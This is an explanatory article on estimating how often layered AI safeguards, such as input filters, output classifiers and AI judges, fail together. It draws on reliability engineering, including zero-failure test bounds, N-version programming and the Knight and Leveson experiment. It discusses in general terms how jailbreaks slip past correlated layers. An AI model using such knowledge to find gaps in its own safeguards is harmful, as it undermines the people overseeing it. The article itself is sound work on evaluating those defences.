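# Statistical limits on estimating how often AI safeguards fail together

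## What is a joint failure rate, and why does correlation matter so much to it?

Companies that offer large language models to the public seldom rely on a single mechanism to prevent harmful output. They train the model to refuse some requests and add filters, often smaller AI models, that read the user's request or the model's answer and block what breaks the rules. Each mechanism is a safeguard layer, and several layers together form a stack. A harmful request gets through the stack only if every layer misses it. Engineers in other fields call the use of several layers defence in depth. Some nuclear plants, for instance, have two separate protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down.

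A second layer is useful to the extent that it catches harmful requests the first one missed. It can perform very well on average and still catch none of those. The joint failure rate, which is the share of harmful inputs that all the layers miss, reflects this overlap in a way that the layers' individual failure rates cannot.

### Two layers and four outcomes

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make a toxic gas at home. An input filter checks the request. If it passes, the model writes an answer, which an output classifier checks before the user sees it. Each layer either stops the attempt or misses it, which gives four possible outcomes. The table shows invented counts of each outcome for 10,000 harmful requests.

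| | Output classifier misses | Output classifier stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Input filter misses** | 11 | 89 | 100 |
| **Input filter stops** | 89 | 9,811 | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

To fill in all four cells, a tester has to turn off the filter's blocking and let the model answer every request, because the output classifier normally doesn't run when the filter blocks a request. The table leaves out harmless requests. A stack also blocks some of those by mistake, usually more with each added layer, but that is a separate problem.

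Each layer here misses 100 requests in 10,000, a failure rate of 1%. Both miss the same 11 requests, a joint failure rate of 0.11%. The conditional miss rate is the share of the filter's misses that the classifier also misses, which is 11 of 100, or 11%. The odds ratio is the classifier's odds of missing when the filter has missed (11 to 89) divided by its odds of missing when the filter has not (89 to 9,811), or about 13.6.

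Two layers are independent if one layer's failure on an input does not change the chance that the other fails on it. If these layers were independent, the odds would be the same in both rows, the odds ratio would be 1, and the joint failure rate would be the product of the two individual rates. That product is 1% of 1%, or one request in 10,000, whereas the table has 11.

A joint failure rate also depends on what counts as a miss. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied safeguards that check the actions an AI agent proposes before the agent carries them out. One safeguard referred 47 of 560 dangerous actions to a human reviewer instead of ruling on them. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether such referrals counted as catches or misses.

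### From the correlation to the joint rate

The correlation φ (phi) measures the dependence between the two layers as a single number. Each layer scores 1 on every request it misses and 0 on every request it stops, and φ is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two layers' scores. It is about 0.10 in the table and would be 0 if the layers failed independently.

Write p_A and p_B for the two failure rates and p_AB for the joint rate. The covariance of two columns of zeros and ones is p_AB − p_A·p_B, which is the gap between the actual joint rate and the independent one. The standard deviation of a column with mean p is √(p(1−p)). A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so rearranging gives

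p_AB = p_A·p_B + φ·√(p_A(1−p_A)·p_B(1−p_B))

The first term is the independent rate, and the second is what dependence adds to it. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply this identity to defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. They point out that it requires both layers to face the same input. An experimenter who tunes one set of prompts against the filter and another against the classifier gets results for two different sets of prompts, and the correlation between those results cannot be used in the formula. A layer that alters the prompt before passing it on causes a similar problem, because the next layer no longer sees what the first one saw.

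Even someone who knows nothing about φ can confine the joint rate between two limits:

max(0, p_A + p_B − 1) ≤ p_AB ≤ min(p_A, p_B)

The upper limit holds because every request that both layers miss is one that the better layer misses. The lower limit is zero unless the layers miss so many requests that their misses must overlap. If two layers miss 60% and 70% of requests, for example, at least 30% of requests must get past both. If two layers each miss 1%, the joint rate can be anywhere from 0 to 1%, and it would be 0.01% if they failed independently. Dependence can therefore lower the joint rate by at most 0.01 percentage points but raise it by up to 0.99. Two such layers would have a φ of about −0.01 if they never failed together and 1 if they always did.

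When the failure rates differ, φ cannot get as far as 1. That value needs identical columns, and identical columns contain the same number of ones. If one layer misses more requests than the other, some of its misses have no partner. Putting the upper limit on p_AB into the identity gives the ceiling, for p_A ≤ p_B:

φ_max = √( p_A(1−p_B) / (p_B(1−p_A)) )

When two layers have failure rates of 1% and 10%, φ can be at most about 0.30. At that maximum, the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses, so it adds nothing. If both layers have failure rates of 1%, a φ of 0.30 still leaves the second catching about 69% of the first one's misses. This means φ values from pairs with different failure rates can't be compared directly, and Yang reports φ both as a raw figure and as a fraction of its maximum.

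### Why a small correlation swamps a rare failure

The next table applies the identity to two layers with equal failure rates. It shows joint misses per million harmful requests, calculated rather than measured.

| Each layer misses | φ = 0 | φ = 0.01 | φ = 0.1 | φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 10,900 | 19,000 | 55,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 199 | 1,090 | 5,050 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 11 | 101 | about 500 |

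If two safeguards each miss 1% of requests and their misses are independent, both will miss about one request in 10,000. A correlation (φ) of 0.1, which would count as weak in most fields, multiplies that joint rate by about 11, and a φ of 0.5 multiplies it by about 50. If each safeguard misses only 0.1% of requests, a φ of 0.1 makes the joint rate about 100 times what it would be under independence.

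If both layers miss at the same rate p, the independent term of the joint rate is p² and the correlation term is roughly φp. Making both layers ten times better at a fixed φ divides the first term by 100 but the second by only 10. The correlation term is larger when φ exceeds roughly p, so for layers that each miss one request in a thousand, a correlation of 0.001 roughly doubles the joint rate. The conditional miss rate, the fraction of the first layer's misses that the second also misses, is p + φ(1−p), which cannot fall below a positive φ. With φ at 0.1, the second layer lets through at least a tenth of what the first missed, however low its average miss rate.

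This reasoning holds φ fixed as the failure rates fall, but real layers may not behave that way. An improvement might leave the odds ratio unchanged instead. Two layers that each fail 1% of the time, with φ = 0.1, have an odds ratio of about 13.5. If their failure rates fall to 0.1% each, the same odds ratio gives a joint failure rate about 13 times the independent one, while the same φ gives about 100 times (again arithmetic from the identity). Anyone who uses a correlation from layers that fail often to estimate the joint failure rate of better layers has to assume that one of these quantities stays constant, and in this example the choice changes the estimate by a factor of nearly eight.

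A second layer still helps when its failures are correlated with the first layer's. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the gain from adding it as p_A times the share of the first layer's misses that it catches, which is positive whenever it catches any. Two 1% layers together let through about half as much as one layer would if φ = 0.5, and about a ninth as much if φ = 0.1. But in both cases the joint rate is well above one in 10,000, and for a severe harm, a decision to release may depend on the claim that it is that low.

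### Multiplying the failure rates

Arguments for layering often rest on that multiplication. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one safety technique that fails with probability 0.01 with ten that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten fail independently, the probability that all of them fail is one in ten billion. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, multiply illustrative miss rates of 40%, 30% and 50% for a chatbot's model, input layer and output layer, which gives a combined miss rate of 6% for one kind of attack.

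Neither group accepts the product as the actual joint failure rate. Dung and Mai also consider the opposite case, in which the ten techniques fail in exactly the same circumstances. The probability that all ten fail is then still 0.1, so the stack is ten times as likely to fail as the one good technique. After comparing seven techniques against seven failure modes, they tentatively conclude that the techniques have many failure modes in common. Darapaneni and colleagues give three reasons why failures are not independent, one of which is that an input that fools one model tends to fool others from the same family.

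Reliability engineers met the same problem earlier, with redundant software. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) hold that if two channels of a protection system each fail on one demand in a thousand, it would be wrong on the face of it to claim that both fail together on one in a million. For AI safeguards, Yang's data suggest that how well multiplying the two rates works depends on the pair. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions both missed 5.2%, although multiplying their rates gives 1.1%. When one of those judges was paired with a fixed set of rules, the joint miss rate was close to the product of their individual rates.

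With many layers, the true joint failure rate can be far higher than the product of the individual rates. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed design for AI guardrails, describes independence as "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact" and includes in its analysis a probability γ that a common cause defeats all the layers at once. Improving the layers or adding more cannot bring the guaranteed joint failure rate below γ. For the ten techniques, a γ of 0.01 would raise the joint failure rate to that of the single technique, a hundred million times the product.

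*CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, corrects for correlation by multiplying the independent rate (the product of the layers' failure rates) to the power 1−ρ by the worst layer's rate to the power ρ. This gives the independent rate at ρ = 0 and the worst layer's rate at ρ = 1, but ρ is not the same measure as φ. For two layers that each fail 1% of the time, ρ = 0.1 gives about 1.6 times the independent rate, while φ = 0.1 gives about 11 times. Using a measured φ of 0.1 as ρ would therefore understate the joint rate roughly sevenfold.

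### Layers and argument legs

Correlation also comes up in discussions of safety cases, the structured arguments developers use to justify releasing a system. A safety case may have two argument legs. One might be that the model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, and the other that the safeguards would hold even if it could. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, note that the informal justification for such arguments resembles the one for redundant software. An assessor with 10% doubt about each leg can multiply the two and report 1% only if the doubts are independent.

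But the 10% expresses uncertainty about a single claim, that this particular model lacks the ability, which is either true or false. An input filter handles thousands of requests, so anyone who runs the classifier on the same requests can count how many both miss. The claim has no such series of outcomes with which to fill a two-by-two table. More testing gives more evidence about whether the claim is true, but it can't measure how often the two legs fail together.

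Littlewood and Rushby dealt with both kinds of number in one system. Their example is a nuclear plant with a complex protection system, which will fail on some small share of demands, and a backup so simple that it might contain no design faults. The backup "either is, or is not, perfect". To interpret the probability of imperfection as a frequency, they treat the backup's program as a random draw from all the programs that could have been written for the job, but nobody can sample that population. They also expect an assessor's beliefs about the two systems to generally be dependent.

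The same applies to the legs of a safety case. A badly chosen set of test questions could undermine two legs at once by making a model look incapable and its safeguards look sound. An assessor who doubts one leg should therefore doubt the other more, but has to justify how much more by argument, because there are no failure counts to estimate it from.

Most of Dung and Mai's ten techniques seem to fail as a whole rather than on particular prompts. The failure modes they list include a sudden jump in AI capabilities and developers' unwillingness to make the sacrifices safety requires. These are conditions in the world at large and don't vary from prompt to prompt. The 0.1 in their example reads most naturally as a degree of belief that a technique fails altogether, and no test set would yield a φ for it. Joint misses by a filter and a classifier can be counted, but in the first table's 10,000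 requests, a correlation of 0.1 adds only ten to the number expected with no correlation.

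## How much failure-free testing does a claim about one failure rate need?

The most direct way to estimate how often all the layers of a stack fail together is to send harmful requests to the whole stack and measure the share that gets through. This share estimates the joint failure rate without φ. But a good stack may let nothing through during the test. The tester then knows that the failure rate is low, but how low a rate they can claim depends on the number of requests.

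### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a stack of safeguards misses a share p of harmful requests, and each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a tester would see no failures in 1,000 trials about 37% of the time, so that result is weak evidence that the rate is lower. With 3,000 trials, this would happen only about 5% of the time.

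By convention, a tester rules out a failure rate if it would produce so long a clean run no more than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. So after n clean trials, the highest failure rate that the results do not rule out at 95% confidence (the upper confidence limit) is about 3/n. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 and the 3 becomes 4.6. The table gives the number of clean trials needed for a range of claims, calculated from the formula.

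| Failure rate claimed | Clean trials, 95% confidence | Clean trials, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

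Suppose two layers each miss 1% of harmful requests. To confirm at 95% confidence that they fail together no more often than they would if their failures were independent, a tester needs about 30,000 harmful requests, none of which gets past both layers. If each layer misses 0.1%, the tester needs about three million. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, mentions a test on the smaller of these scales, with about 46,000 demands on the reactor protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

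The upper limit is not an estimate of the true rate. A stack that misses one request in 10,000 has about a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure, which would give it the same limit of 1 in 1,000 as a stack that never misses. A stack that misses one in 2,000 easily meets the claim of 1 in 1,000 but would fail the test about 78% of the time. Developers who want a good chance of passing therefore need a stack much better than the claim, or a test that allows some failures.

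Tolerating one failure makes the test longer. The tester now has to add up the chances of seeing no failure and of seeing exactly one:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

If one trial fails, it takes about 4.7/p trials to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, or 6.6/p for 99% confidence. With one failure in 3,000 trials, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 0.16%, compared with 0.10% if none fail.

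Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, calculated such numbers for another reactor protection case. The utility wanted 99% confidence that the software would fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands, which are situations where it has to shut the reactor down. Reaching that confidence takes 4,603 demands if the software never fails, 6,636 if it fails once and 18,779 if it fails nine times.

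A regulator won't license software with a known fault, so the utility has to fix the fault and test again. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the original test. Littlewood and Wright objected that software put through the same test repeatedly will eventually pass by luck, however bad it is. Under their rule, the earlier failure still counts. If it came on the 1,000th demand, the repaired software has to handle another 5,635 without failing, which is more than the original test required. If it came at the end of the original test, 2,033 more are enough. The rule doesn't allow for a repair that introduces a new fault. If a developer patches a filter after each miss and reruns the same number of prompts, the filter will eventually pass by luck, and each patch can introduce a new fault.

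### Ten billion hours

The required testing time becomes impractical when a failure could bring down an aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software that may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. They treated it as a black box, checking only whether its outputs were right. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the requirement implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. The first failure would then take 1.14 million years on average to appear with one copy under test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

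Butler and Finelli calculate that a test that stops at the first failure, and is set to reject good software only 5% of the time, would accept software ten times worse than required more than half the time. Reducing the chance of accepting such bad software to 1% means waiting for three failures, which takes 342 years with 10,000 copies.

A requirement of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour isn't excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, estimate that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft is likely to carry many critical systems.

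Testers have usually watched the software improve as they fixed bugs, so they have more evidence than tests of the final version alone provide. A reliability growth model fits a curve to that history and extrapolates it. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program, A1, failed on 98% of inputs with one bug removed and on 0.077% with six removed. On the fitted curve, the failure rate drops about fourfold with each bug removed.

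For software that handles ten inputs a second, the aviation requirement allows a failure rate of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The trend for program A1 would reach that rate only after 23 bugs were removed, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs in the experiment, the time to find the last bug ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures assume that a trend seen at failure rates near one in a thousand continues down to a few in a quadrillion.

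Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to turn up first, so those that remain are harder to find, and fixing each one reduces the failure rate less. Littlewood and Strigini show this effect in data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

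Littlewood considers uncertainty about the last fix a more serious objection than the testing time needed. A bad fix can make software worse by any amount, and the tester can't judge its effect from the failures that came before it. His cautious approach is to count only the failure-free running since the last change, which brings the tester back to the zero-failure bound. Writing several versions of the program doesn't avoid the problem, since testing would still have to show that the versions fail together no more often than the claimed rate.

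### What a clean record predicts

An operator can't work out how likely a system is to run for the next year without failing from an upper confidence limit on its failure rate alone. Littlewood and Wright warn against treating a system as though its failure rate were known to be 1 in 1,000 when testing has only shown, with 99% confidence, that the rate is no higher than that. In a Bayesian reading, which assigns probabilities to the failure rate itself, there is still a 1% chance that the rate is higher, and the system could even fail every time.

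Littlewood and Strigini calculated the chance of future failure-free running directly. They describe an observer's beliefs about the failure rate before the test, called the prior, by a gamma distribution with two parameters, a and b. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of a further t hours without failure is

R(t) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

Treating all failure rates as equally plausible beforehand represents an observer with very little prior knowledge. This corresponds to a = 1 and b = 0, which reduces the formula to t₀/(t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, the result is one half, so a clean period gives even odds of an equally long clean period to come. Such an observer therefore needs to see 10⁹ clean hours before claiming a median time to failure of 10⁹ hours.

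Nearly the same result holds for separate trials. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible before testing, then after 3,000 requests without a failure, there is about a 50% chance that the next 3,000 will also be failure-free, and about a 10% chance that the next 27,000 will be.

The choice of prior is open to dispute, and Littlewood and Strigini call their own rather unrealistic. A more usual way to express ignorance, with a and b both close to zero, gives no usable prediction when the test has produced no failures. They therefore also asked what an observer would have to believe beforehand for a short test to be enough. Suppose the required median time to failure is a million hours and the system has run for 1,000 hours without failure. One prior that leads to the conclusion that the system meets the requirement gives it a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours before the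 test, and the test raises this only to 50%.

That confidence would have to come from other evidence, such as the development method's track record. If a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and nobody knew anything about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes in five projects, that chance is 6/7, so the next product has a one-in-seven chance of falling short. Mathematical proof could also provide evidence, but a proof applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may be wrong.

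Littlewood and Strigini accept that several kinds of evidence together justify more confidence than any one alone. A Bayesian calculation can base its prior on a method's record and then update it with the test results, which makes the reasoning open to inspection. But they expected the gain to be modest, far short of the several orders of magnitude that aviation needed. They suggested instead designing the surrounding system so that it doesn't depend on nearly perfect software. They point to guidance for the British nuclear industry that didn't let anyone assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. A plant that needs a lower probability has to add separate safety mechanisms, and then the rate at which those mechanisms fail together matters.

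Twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, considered the basic message still valid. Some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail on no more than one demand in a billion, a hundred times stricter than the figure they give for Sizewell B's. But faster, cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Littlewood and Strigini argued that other doubts matter more in such tests, such as whether the test equipment works properly and whether each output is judged correctly.

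They also corrected a common misreading of the earlier paper, which other writers had cited as setting a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ on what testing can show. The limit actually depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for. They said that if they were rewriting the paper, they would put more weight on confidence, meaning the probability that a claim is true given all the doubts about the evidence and assumptions behind it.

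### The conditions behind the arithmetic

The formula (1 − p)ⁿ holds only if the trials are independent and all have the same failure rate. The test inputs must also follow the operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs the system will meet in use, and the tester must recognise every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) set out these conditions in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* because they thought an international standard had left them unclear.

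The standard IEC 61508 covers the safety of electronic control systems. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. An annex lists how much failure-free experience supports each level, measured in demands or, for systems that work continuously, in hours. The figures below come from the copy in Daniels and Tudor (2022), *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

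| SIL | Failure probability per demand | Clean demands, 95% / 99% | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours, 95% / 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 / 460 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million / 4.6 million |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 / 4,600 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million / 46 million |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 / 46,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million / 460 million |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 / 460,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion / 4.6 billion |

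One entry differs from Ladkin and Littlewood's copy, which has 460,000 hours for SIL 1 at 99% confidence. That looks like a misprint, since 99% confidence can't require fewer hours than 95%. Each number is 3 (for 95% confidence) or 4.6 (for 99%) divided by the stricter end of the band. Ladkin and Littlewood's own table uses the looser end, so its counts are a tenth as large. For example, 30,000 clean demands are enough for SIL 4 in their table but only for SIL 3 in the annex.

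Assessors told Ladkin that many developers want to put their operating hours into such a table and read off a level. Ladkin and Littlewood say this generally won't work. Their main example is a client with logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system. The system's behavior may depend on everything it has received since it started up, so they count a whole run, from start-up to shut-down, as one trial. The hours then don't measure the number of trials. For the logs to count as evidence, the new user would also have to reproduce the same distribution of whole input histories. For a chatbot that keeps earlier messages in its context, the equivalent trial is an entire conversation.

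They insist that inputs have exactly the same distribution in use as in the test, not just a similar one. For example, a particular combination of inputs switches some software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. The operating records are unlikely to contain that combination. If it occurs occasionally in the new application, the software will fail occasionally, although the two input distributions differ at only one point. In a milder case, Littlewood describes intensive tests of the Sizewell B software. The test cases were not statistically representative of real demands, so the tests supported no direct claim about the software's reliability.

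Daniels and Tudor reject the calculation for most software. In one of their examples, a counter overflows on the 65,536th run, so the program is certain to fail after 65,535 clean runs. In another, a program mishandles 29 February and could run for 35,040 hours without trouble, then fail the next day. They also doubt that running a million copies for an hour each is as informative as running one copy for a million hours. They would accept the calculation for something like a simple interlock that keeps no memory of earlier inputs. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, likewise does not assign failure rates to software based on how it was developed.

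Littlewood's answer to this kind of objection is that a software fault may be entirely deterministic, but the arrival of the input that triggers it is not, so probabilities are unavoidable. The bound also holds for the average failure rate in both examples. After 65,535 failure-free runs, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about one failure in 22,000 runs, and the counter fails once in 65,536. The leap-year fault is within its limit too. However, the assumption that every trial is equally risky is false in both cases. A bound on the average rate is therefore of little use to an operator with 1,000 copies of the leap-year program, because they will all fail on the same day.

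### When tests run faster than use

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception to their conclusion. Let R be the time it takes to test one input, K the number of inputs per hour in real use, t the length of the mission in hours and P the probability of failure allowed for the mission. The expected testing time until the first failure is then about

R·K·t / P

If R is a tenth of a second and the aviation requirement is the same as before, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing. A system that receives one input an hour needs about 32 years, and one that receives one a month needs 16 days. Testing against even an extreme requirement can therefore take a reasonable time if the system is rarely used and quick to test.

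They didn't expect this to help with flight software. Its designers can do little to slow its inputs, and systems with slower inputs usually take longer to process each one. Someone also has to check whether each output was correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

AI safeguards fit the exception much better because a tester can run many prompts in parallel without waiting for real users to send harmful requests. If each trial takes ten seconds and 1,000 run at once, three million trials take a little over eight hours. If the claim covers a period of time, the failure rate it requires still depends on how many requests arrive in that period. Suppose a service expects a million harmful requests a year and its developer wants at most a 1% chance that any of them gets through. The stack then needs a failure rate of about 1 in 100 million. Confirming that takes 300 million failure-free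 trials, which would be expensive but would take only about five weeks at the same speed.

When trials are this cheap, the test conditions limit the claim more than the number of trials does. One difficulty is grading. A person who spent one minute on each of three million answers would need 50,000 hours, so a tester will probably use another AI model as the grader. If the grader misses half of the harmful answers at random, the test has to be twice as long to support the same claim. If the grader always misses one kind of harmful answer, no number of failure-free trials can set an upper limit on how often the stack lets that kind through.

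Keeping the trials independent is also hard at this scale. Few testers can write three million unrelated prompts, and if software generates variations on a smaller set, the prompt count overstates the number of independent trials. Suppose all three million come from 300 templates. If the stack treats every prompt from the same template alike, the test amounts to 300 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 1% instead of one in a million.

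## Can testing each layer separately replace testing them together?

If a developer could test two layers separately and multiply the results, about 6,000 failure-free trials (3,000 per layer) would support a joint failure rate of one in a million. Testing the layers together takes about three million trials.

Software engineers hoped for a similar saving from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. All the versions run on every input, and a voter passes on the majority's answer. According to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the idea dates from 1978 and its cost was a major obstacle, but people have begun experimenting with many versions again now that language models write programs cheaply. The early research examined whether programs that people write separately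 also fail independently.

### What the single failure rates leave out

Butler and Finelli consider three versions and a voter. The system fails when at least two versions fail on the same input. Write p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the single failure rates, p₁₂ for the rate at which versions 1 and 2 fail together, and so on. Then

P_sys = p₁₂ + p₁₃ + p₂₃ − 2p₁₂₃

The last term corrects the sum, which counts an input that defeats all three versions three times instead of once. Each joint rate equals the product of the single rates plus whatever is left over, for example

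p₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (p₁₂ − p₁p₂)

Splitting every term this way divides P_sys into two parts. One contains only single rates:

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

The other contains the interaction terms:

(p₁₂ − p₁p₂) + (p₁₃ − p₁p₃) + (p₂₃ − p₂p₃) − 2(p₁₂₃ − p₁p₂p₃)

A stack of two safeguards has a single interaction term, the covariance p_AB − p_A·p_B.

Assuming independence sets all the interaction terms to zero. If each version fails on one input in a million, the system then fails on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, the chance of a failure in any given hour is about one in 100 million. By the zero-failure bound, testers could support each version's rate by running three million inputs without a failure, which would take five weeks. Supporting the system's rate directly would take about 32,000 years at the same speed.

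Without assuming that the versions fail independently, a tester can learn very little about system failures from each version's failure rate. Butler and Finelli put the chance of a system failure in an hour anywhere between zero and about 1%. Their upper figure counts any version's failure as a system failure. Because the system uses a voter, it fails only when at least two versions fail, so the true ceiling is about half that. The range is still enormous.

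Whenever two versions fail together, the system fails, so no pair's joint rate can exceed P_sys. For the system to fail less than once in a billion hours, each pair must also fail together less often than that, so the tester still has to measure something as rare as system failure. Showing that P_sys is small without estimating each joint rate may be possible in principle, but Butler and Finelli think it very unlikely that anyone could do so, because the formula doesn't multiply those rates by any other small number.

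A formula that calculates the interaction terms from quantities that moderate testing can measure would avoid this problem. The simplest such formula is independence, which sets these terms to zero. Butler and Finelli see no way to justify any other formula for very reliable systems. Programming errors come from human reasoning, so no physical law supplies the formula. It would have to come from experiments, which yield data on joint failures only when such failures are fairly common.

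### A hundred years without a joint failure

Butler and Finelli illustrate the danger with versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, their joint failure rate would be around 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the real rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, a test lasting 100 years would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failures. The tester would see roughly nine failures in each version, none of them shared, and might well conclude that the versions are independent. The tester's estimate for the system, 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, would then be too low by a factor of about 300.

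The same thing can happen in an affordable test of AI safeguards. Suppose two layers each miss one harmful request in 1,000, and both miss the same request in 10 cases per million, compared with one per million if their failures were independent. In a test of 30,000 harmful requests, each layer would miss about 30, and there is a 74% chance that they would have no misses in common.

Butler and Finelli list three results that an experiment on joint failures can have:

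- It shows that independence does not hold for a system of low reliability.
- It shows that independence does hold for a system of low reliability.
- It produces no joint failures, but the test was too short to show that a potentially very reliable system has independent versions.

None of these confirms independence at very low failure rates. Applying a finding from an unreliable system to a reliable one is extrapolation, and observing no joint failures is compatible with a wide range of rates. For instance, a year without a joint failure gives an upper confidence limit of about one in 3,000 hours. If the versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, independence predicts a joint failure about once in 33 million hours. The test can't distinguish that rate from any other between it and the upper limit. An experiment can still refute independence when the dependence is strong enough to show.

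This is less of a problem for layers that miss one request in ten. They may fail together often enough for a test to measure the dependence between their failures, though the result would apply only to those layers on that kind of request.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known experiment of this kind refuted the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine the same specification for a program that reads simulated radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students wrote 27 versions and were told not to discuss them with each other. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that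 the tests would not remove the faults the versions had in common.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs. They checked the answers against another program that had been tested on several million cases. A version failed if it crashed or if any of its 241 results for an input differed from that program's. Six versions never failed, the worst failed on about 1% of inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. Yet two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

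They used the 27 versions' individual failure rates to calculate the chance that two or more would fail on the same input if failures were independent. With rates p₁ to p₂₇, the chance that none fails is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇). The chance of a joint failure is 1 minus both this and the chance of exactly one failure. From their counts, that is about 127 inputs in a million, a tenth of the number they saw. The gap was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at 99% confidence.

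Versions from different universities also failed together. The table shows four pairs, each with one version from Virginia and one from Irvine. The numbers of joint failures expected under independence are calculated from the failure counts.

| Versions | Failures of each, per million | Joint failures expected | Joint failures seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 12 | 71 and 427 | 0.03 | 71 |
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 2 | 325 |
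| 3 and 22 | 2,297 and 9,656 | 22 | 52 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 |

Versions 7 and 12 each failed far less often than versions 6 and 22, but they both failed on the same input nearly five times as often, because every input that caused version 7 to fail also caused version 12 to fail. Someone who had only tested the versions separately would therefore have chosen the pair that failed together more often. The failures of versions 6 and 22 were statistically consistent with independence.

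Some of the students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. This fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, all 37 on inputs where the first program also failed. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs.

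Redundancy still helped. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (Knight and Leveson, 1990) summarizes the data and gives an average failure rate of 0.004% for groups of three versions with a voter, about 17 times lower than for a single version. Based on the individual versions' failure counts, the rate would have been about 640 times lower than for a single version if the versions had failed independently.

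### The criticisms

Nearly all the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who promoted N-version programming, and three of his former students. They argued that their own experiments had given different results and that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. They also objected that the programs were small and written by students for a class, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few.

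Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA experiments had never tested for independence. One of those experiments reported that identical faults were rare, but faults don't have to be identical to cause joint failures. Many of the joint failures in Knight and Leveson's own programs came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the code. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) describes these faults and offers an explanation of why they coincide.

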